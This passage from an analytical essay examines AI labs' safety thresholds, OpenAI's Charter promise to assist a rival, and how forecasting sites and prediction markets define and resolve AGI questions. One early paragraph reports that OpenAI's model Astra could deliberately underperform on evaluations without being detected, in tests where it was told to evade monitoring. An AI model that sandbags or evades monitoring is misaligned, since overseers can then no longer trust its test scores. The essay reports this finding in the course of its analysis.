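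OpenAI reported bad news within hours, while two presidents avoided doing so for years. Part of the reason is that OpenAI had much less to lose from its finding. It released Astra two days after confirming the rating. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, barred further work on any model that still rated Critical after safeguards. In 2026 the test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that they did. Customers can also see from a Critical rating that the model is powerful, so the rating is not much of a penalty.

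A mild consequence makes an honest finding more likely, but it shifts the hard decision to another question. In September, the most important question was whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI judged that too. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% had to get past further filters. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities before extending access to others.

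OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reports a more worrying result for rules that rely on tests. When researchers pushed Astra to do worse than it could on an evaluation, it could do so undetected. OpenAI cautions that such findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Even so, a company can trust a low score only if it has reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could.

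### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The best-known safety rule to use the word "AGI" is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. This is meant to prevent a last-minute race that leaves no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

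This trigger is a forecast, so nobody can observe when it is met. A forecaster who puts the chance at 45% and one who puts it at 55% barely disagree, yet only the second would have OpenAI stop competing. Someone must also decide what AGI is and whether the rival is "value-aligned", and the Charter names no outside judge. The phrase "better than even" has a poor record, too. American intelligence used it about North Korea in 1993, and the CIA later left the odds out of its account.

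The promise may already apply. In July 2026 Altman called AGI very close, and one analyst estimated that OpenAI had by then gone about a year without the best model. If both were right, and the leading rival cared enough about safety, OpenAI should arguably have been helping that rival. There is no sign that OpenAI considered doing so.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. Altman (2026) didn't mention it in *Our principles*, which set out five new principles in April. In the Closest passage, he expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work. But in August the Charter was still on its website with the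 promise intact, and the company had not announced a withdrawal. OpenAI is probably no longer acting on the promise.

An early declaration of AGI could also end the promise, since the promise applies only if another project gets close "before we do". OpenAI could then say that the race was over and that it owed nobody any help, just when a safety agreement between the leading companies might be most useful. Here, declaring AGI would change what OpenAI has to do, contrary to Kapoor and Narayanan's view that such a declaration is not actionable.

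### How sure is sure enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they knew that a threshold had been crossed. Whether that is wise depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when it has. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of waiting = p × L

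Acting is better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to

act when p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, the company should act once the probability p that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. It should act even when it thinks the model is probably safe. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should wait until p passed 50%.

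The rule assumes that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half of it, L falls from 20 to 10 in the calculation, and the company should act at about 9%. This figure is higher because a weaker safeguard gives the company less reason to use it. A company whose safeguards are weak should look for stronger ones, including not releasing the model.

Neither company published a probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 30% chance, which would make a safeguard well worth having at these costs, or a 0.1% chance, which would make it a waste. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a danger treats the loss as almost infinitely worse than the cost. That may be reasonable for a filter that few users notice, but not for abandoning a model.

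The same arithmetic applies to the White House in 1987. Suppose officials thought losing Pakistan's help in Afghanistan was 20 times as bad as wrongly certifying that it had no bomb. They would have wanted to be more than 95% sure that Pakistan had a bomb before admitting it, and a source who spoke of two screwdriver turns would not have been enough. But Congress had already weighed those harms when it passed the law, and the administration reopened the decision through a certification that was only supposed to report a fact.

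### The cost of false alarms

Most alarms from a rule that acts at 5% will be false, 19 out of every 20 if p is exactly 5% each time. Critics of low thresholds worry that engineers will then treat the next warning as a formality, customers will switch to a company with fewer interruptions, and managers will quietly raise the threshold. OpenAI already warns in *Path to Astra* that its monitors may pause legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work.

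This is a good objection, and the formula can account for it. Suppose each false alarm damages the rule's credibility by as much as its direct cost, which doubles C to 2. The company should then act at a probability of 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. Suppose also that people have become so careless that the safeguards prevent only half the loss. The probability rises to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. False alarms are a reason to require a higher probability before acting, but in this example it stays far below the level at which anyone would say the model was probably dangerous.

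The objection is much stronger when the action is drastic, because the harm of a needless war can't reasonably be set at 1. Hymans says that people who preferred to count fissile material asked whether it wasn't better to be safe than sorry. He also notes that before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, American analysts greatly exaggerated the country's nuclear progress, partly because of some imported aluminium tubes.

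It therefore makes sense to take cheap measures on weak evidence and keep expensive ones for strong evidence. If the possible loss is 20, a security upgrade that costs 1 is justified at a probability of about 5%, while a measure that costs 20, such as withholding a valuable model for a year, needs better than even odds. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026 when it began by restricting its own use of Astra and kept testing. Congress had a similar option in 1987. Representative James Leach complained that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and suggested cutting only part of Pakistan's aid. Reagan would have found that easier to accept, and Pakistan might have lost some aid over its enrichment three years before it lost its F-16s.

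## How forecasts about AGI are settled

Forecasting sites publish probabilities for AGI every day, but readers can't use them without knowing which event each one refers to. On one site the event includes a robot assembling a model Ferrari, and on another it is an announcement by OpenAI. Brockman's remarks in September 2026 might have counted as such an announcement, but they had no bearing on whether a robot could assemble the model.

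### From question to answer

A forecast starts with a question and its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters give probabilities or trade contracts until the event happens or a deadline passes. Someone then compares the evidence with the criteria and resolves the question, which means setting its official answer. Depending on the site, the resolver may be a staff member, the question's author or a crowd of anonymous voters.

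Metaculus is a forecasting site where nobody stakes money. To predict when an event will happen, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. The site combines their forecasts and publishes a median, the date by which the group sees an even chance of the event. Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet real money. A contract typically pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. Manifold runs similar markets with play money.

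### A video game and a model Ferrari

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the date of a single system that could:

- pass a text-only Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, such as working out what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
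- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The Metaculus question on AGI requires a single unified system, so that a chatbot combined with a game-playing program would not qualify. Metaculus lists the question's author only by first name, but he is presumably the physicist Anthony Aguirre, since Aguirre co-founded the site. Aguirre opposes building AGI.

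By February 2026 only the video game was left, according to a post by Ethan Mollick summarised by Blockchain News. But he credited models as old as GPT-3 with meeting some of the other items, and the question requires a single system to meet all of them.

The limit on SAT papers is an odder obstacle. It made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorising, but developers now train models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers. Under a literal reading of the rule, even a model that proves new theorems could fail because its training data included too many of them. The rule's author wrote it for an earlier kind of machine, as the FAI did with its landing rule.

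Metaculus's stricter question asks for the first "general" AI system. A Manifold market that copies it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces the rules. One system must:

- survive a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read
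- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each

The robot requirement is probably the biggest obstacle for companies that mainly build language models. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the exam questions, leaves physical skills out of his own definition of AGI, so a system could score 100% on his scale and still fail this requirement. The Turing test is awkward because developers train their public models to identify themselves as AI, so somebody would have to prepare a version that poses as human.

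The copied rules may not match the original. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which recorded the criteria in February 2026, includes the 90% average but does not include the 75% minimum in each subject. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the 57th would average 94%, so it would pass under Longterm Wiki's wording but fail under Manifold's. Yet Manifold's market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus's question.

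In the second half of 2026, Metaculus had resolved neither question. About 1,800 people had forecast the weak question, and the middle half of their combined probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the strict question, with about 1,900 forecasters, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Earlier medians on Metaculus show how the estimates had moved:

| When recorded | Median, weak question | Median, strict question |
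|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

According to Metaculus, the weak question's median date moved almost 14 months later between July 2025 and June 2026, although AI improved a great deal in that time. Forecasters had probably noticed little effort to run all four tests, including SAT mathematics, on one system. A forecast based on a test is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run it, and companies gain little publicity from testing a system on a 1980s video game.

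### Dating AGI after the fact

The strict question resolves when the first of three things happens. Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

Metaculus dates AGI to the day someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, in a talk, press release, paper or other report, rather than to the day the question is decided. The weak question has the same rule. If researchers showed in 2028 that Astra could pass all four of the weak question's tests, the answer would be the date in 2026 when Astra and its capabilities were first described publicly.

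Even then they would have to choose a day. OpenAI wrote about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, described the model more fully on 1 September and launched it on 3 September. A difference of 27 days hardly matters in a forecast made a decade ahead, but it could decide a bet with a deadline at the end of August.

Backdating has the advantage that a committee can take a year to agree without delaying the recorded date of AGI. It also lets a forecaster in December 2026 sensibly put some probability on dates that have already passed. But because the rule requires a public description, a secret machine counts only from the day somebody describes it publicly. Colossus, for example, would be dated to the 1970s.

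Backdating the arrival of AGI causes problems for forecasts that are timed from it. Other Metaculus questions are about the world five years after AGI. In one, forecasters predict the share of Americans who will have jobs, and their median forecast is 39.7%, compared with about 60% in recent years. If a committee decided in 2032 that AGI had arrived in 2026, that forecast would apply to 2031, which would already have passed.

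### Paying on a company's word

Polymarket and Kalshi avoid testing AI systems altogether. Their contracts depend on what a company announces.

Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), from ClearMarket, which catalogues such contracts, quotes the rule. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket gave the contract a C for clarity, partly because it names several sources but has no rule for conflicts between them. On 3 June 2026 the price implied a 12% chance, though traders had bet only about $78,000 in total.

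Kalshi has at least two AGI contracts, both available through Solflare, a digital wallet. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the broader contract, which covers any company, requires the company to state officially and explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Statements about systems that are "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" don't count. Kalshi can verify the announcement through the company, company filings and about twenty news organisations, whose employees may not trade the contract.

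Kalshi's other contract is much shorter and covers only OpenAI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone to verify this and lists no excluded phrases.

| Deadline | OpenAI announces (prices to April 2026) | Any company announces (prices from June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | – |
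| Before 2028 | 26% | – |
| Before 2029 | – | 64% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 71% |
| Before 2031 | – | 73% |

The prices come from different months, so the 27-point gap for announcements before 2030 is only a rough measure. Still, it suggests that traders saw a substantial chance that another company would declare AGI and OpenAI would not.

An announcement is far easier to check than an ability. But when a contract depends on an announcement, the company can decide the result by its choice of words, and its employees may know those words in advance. In late 2025 The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Kalshi's broader contract bars people who hold inside information, though that is hard to enforce. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports a deeper objection from Gary Marcus, who called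 Jensen Huang's post of 6 September an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Because these contracts are designed to pay out on corporate fiat, they are reasonable forecasts of what companies will say, but traders who buy them as forecasts of AGI have misread them.

### One briefing under five rules

Applying each set of rules to Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" on 3 September gives different answers.

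| Contract or question | Do his remarks count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | No | He did not say that Astra had passed the four tests |
| Metaculus, strict | No | He did not say that Astra could meet the criteria, including the robot task |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Arguable | He represents OpenAI, but he gave a personal opinion |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Probably not | OpenAI did not announce that it had attained AGI |
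| Kalshi, any company | Almost certainly not | No company made an official and explicit statement |

Traders who had bet on "yes" at Polymarket could make a respectable case. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking to reporters at a product launch, and Fried reported that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI. The traders could also cite press coverage such as Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, which put the claim in its headline.

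Traders on the other side could reply that Brockman sidestepped a question about a formal declaration in the exchange Siegler quotes, so the reporting did not amount to a consensus that OpenAI had announced anything. "No" is the better reading, because a representative who makes an announcement speaks for the company, and Brockman took care not to do so. But the case is close enough that a trader could be right about every fact concerning Astra and still lose money.

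Slightly different wording would have reversed the answer. A Manifold market, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, counted a claim by any top OpenAI executive and named Brockman as an example. If the market had run for another year, his personal opinion would probably have been enough to resolve it as yes.

Huang's "AGI has arrived" does not meet Kalshi's broader rule, which requires a company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI. Huang was crediting OpenAI's model. His remark in March, "we've achieved AGI", comes closer to meeting the rule, since "we" could mean Nvidia or humanity. The contract was still trading in June, so either it opened after the March remark or Kalshi did not count the remark.

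No reports have emerged that Polymarket or Kalshi paid out on these contracts after September, or that anyone formally disputed them. Polymarket's contract still allows for a late announcement until the end of December.

### Why a believer might pay only 17 cents

The price of an announcement contract combines the chance that AGI exists with the chance that somebody announces it. Let A mean that AGI exists by the deadline, and Y that a qualifying announcement is made. Then

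chance of "yes" = P(A) × P(Y given A) + P(not A) × P(Y given not A)

Take a trader who thinks AGI is 80% likely by the deadline. She expects OpenAI to announce it only 20% of the time if it exists, because of the legal risk and the argument that would follow. She also allows a 5% chance of a false announcement if it doesn't exist. All these values are invented. The chance of "yes" is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

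The buyer should pay no more than 17 cents for the contract, even though she thinks AGI will probably have arrived. A reader who treated that price as her estimate of the chance of AGI would wrongly conclude that she was a sceptic.

The price also doesn't track changes in beliefs about AI well. If she lowers her probability of AGI from 80% to 40%, the result falls only from 17% to 11%. If she keeps it at 80% but thinks OpenAI would announce AGI half the time, the result rises to 41%. A rumour about whether OpenAI's lawyers would allow an announcement could therefore move the price more than a scientific breakthrough.

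It is also impossible to work out the chance of AGI from a market price without knowing how likely traders think a true or a false announcement is. Polymarket's price in June was 12%. If the chance of a false announcement is still 5%, that price implies a 20% chance of AGI if traders thought OpenAI would announce real AGI 40% of the time, but an 88% chance if they thought it would do so 13% of the time.

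If the deadline passes without an announcement, the probability the trader gives to AGI existing should fall only from 80% to about 77% on her original numbers, because she expected no announcement whether or not AGI existed.

### The suit that wasn't

In 2025, Polymarket traders argued over the meaning of the word "suit". They had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July. He had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but at a NATO summit in late June he appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news organisations called the outfit a suit. The market was to be settled by a consensus of credible reporting, and its rules did not define "suit".

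Polymarket leaves disputes over outcomes to an outside system run by UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a short period, the answer stands. If people object repeatedly, the question goes to the holders of UMA's tokens, whose votes are weighted by the tokens they have committed. In July 2025, after a series of disputes, they voted that Zelensky had not worn a suit. ClearMarket lists the same system as the arbiter for Polymarket's AGI contract, although only approved users may now propose an answer there.

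Token voting can end an argument quickly, and no official can decide the result alone. But UMA rewards holders who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't, so a sensible voter tries to guess how the others will vote. This works well when the truth is obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to vote for it. When the meaning of a word like "suit" is unclear, voters may vote for whichever reading they think is popular.

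Some traders accused large token holders of voting to protect their own bets. That is hard to prove, since holders can be anonymous, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a holder has committed $1 million in tokens, would lose 0.1% of it for voting with the minority, and has bet $50,000 on "no". By voting dishonestly, the holder would risk $1,000 to protect $50,000. Polymarket's AGI contract was small enough in June to limit the damage, but trading could grow quickly if OpenAI came close to declaring AGI.

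The facts about Zelensky were clear because everybody could look at the photographs. With AGI, voters would have to interpret an executive's remarks and a term that has no agreed meaning. Traders on the play-money market *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* had already noticed this problem. One of them wrote, "Right now we're betting on how some mod [site moderator] will interpret" the question.

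Exchanges can reduce these disputes by writing better rules, as Kalshi did with its list of excluded phrases. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* reports that the exchange has also built an AI agent to deal with problems in the wording of its contracts. Although such an agent could have pointed out that nobody had defined "suit", it could not have found a definition of AGI that both sides would accept.

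### Tests, councils and narrower questions

A strict test makes forecasters commit to a standard before they know which system will take it, but a system may pass without having what people meant by AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that meets every criterion but can't create truly new capabilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. The market was tiny, and its author will settle it according to whether he feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI, so the price is partly a forecast of his personal judgment.

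Tests can also be too hard. Forrester argues that several of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Even with strict rules, someone must judge whether they have been met. Metaculus accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration of the robot task, and its administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

Expert councils rely openly on judgement, so their members can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, as the committee that dates American recessions did in 2020. But forecasters then have to predict what the experts will decide. A council chaired by Tyler Cowen might have dated AGI to 2025, while one led by Marcus would probably not have declared it yet. Whoever appoints the members can therefore largely determine the date, and the person who wrote the strict Metaculus question appoints two of the three. He could make his committee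 more convincing by naming the experts in advance, including at least one who disagrees with him, and asking them to publish how they would judge today's models.

Forecasters can also ask narrower questions, such as when AI will run a research project without help or assemble a model Ferrari, and check each answer separately. Metaculus already asks what the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 will be before 2027, and the median forecast is 96.5. However, these questions don't test whether a single system is general, because a different system could achieve each result. Separate forecasts also don't give the chance that all the events will happen. If four abilities each have an 80% chance of arriving by 2028, the chance that all four do could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how their arrivals are correlated.

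For most practical purposes, the narrower questions are the best choice, because a hospital or an army needs to know what AI will be able to do and can choose the abilities that matter to it. A council is better for dating "AGI" itself, since that date depends on judgement. Strict tests are most useful for tracking opinion, because a question that stays the same for six years shows how expectations have changed, even if people no longer like the definition.

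### Averaging forecasts of different events

Combining these forecasts into one date would produce a date that doesn't correspond to any definition of AGI. The midpoint between Metaculus's two latest medians is in April 2029, but one median is for a system that can finish Montezuma's Revenge, and the other is for a system that can also assemble a Ferrari.

The average can also move later when AI advances. Suppose a system passes the weak question's tests in 2027, and Metaculus resolves the question and removes it from the calculation. Only the strict question would be left, so the combined date would jump 19 months, from April 2029 to November 2030.

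Averaging forecasts makes disagreements about definitions look like uncertainty about the future. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next ten years. One uses the weak definition and is certain AGI will arrive in 2027, while the other uses the strict definition and is certain it will arrive in 2031. Their combined forecast is 2029, give or take two years. A reader would think they were unsure how fast AI will improve, though neither is.

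Contracts on announcements make AGI forecasts even harder to compare. In late 2025, The Information reported an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, alongside a Manifold market that gave even odds of AGI arriving before 2036. One person could hold both views without contradiction, because the first is about what one company will say within a year and the second is about whether a machine will exist within a decade.

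Someone who needs a single date can get one by choosing one definition of AGI and asking every forecaster when it will be met. If the choice of definition is in doubt, it is clearer to publish the dates side by side, each with its criteria.
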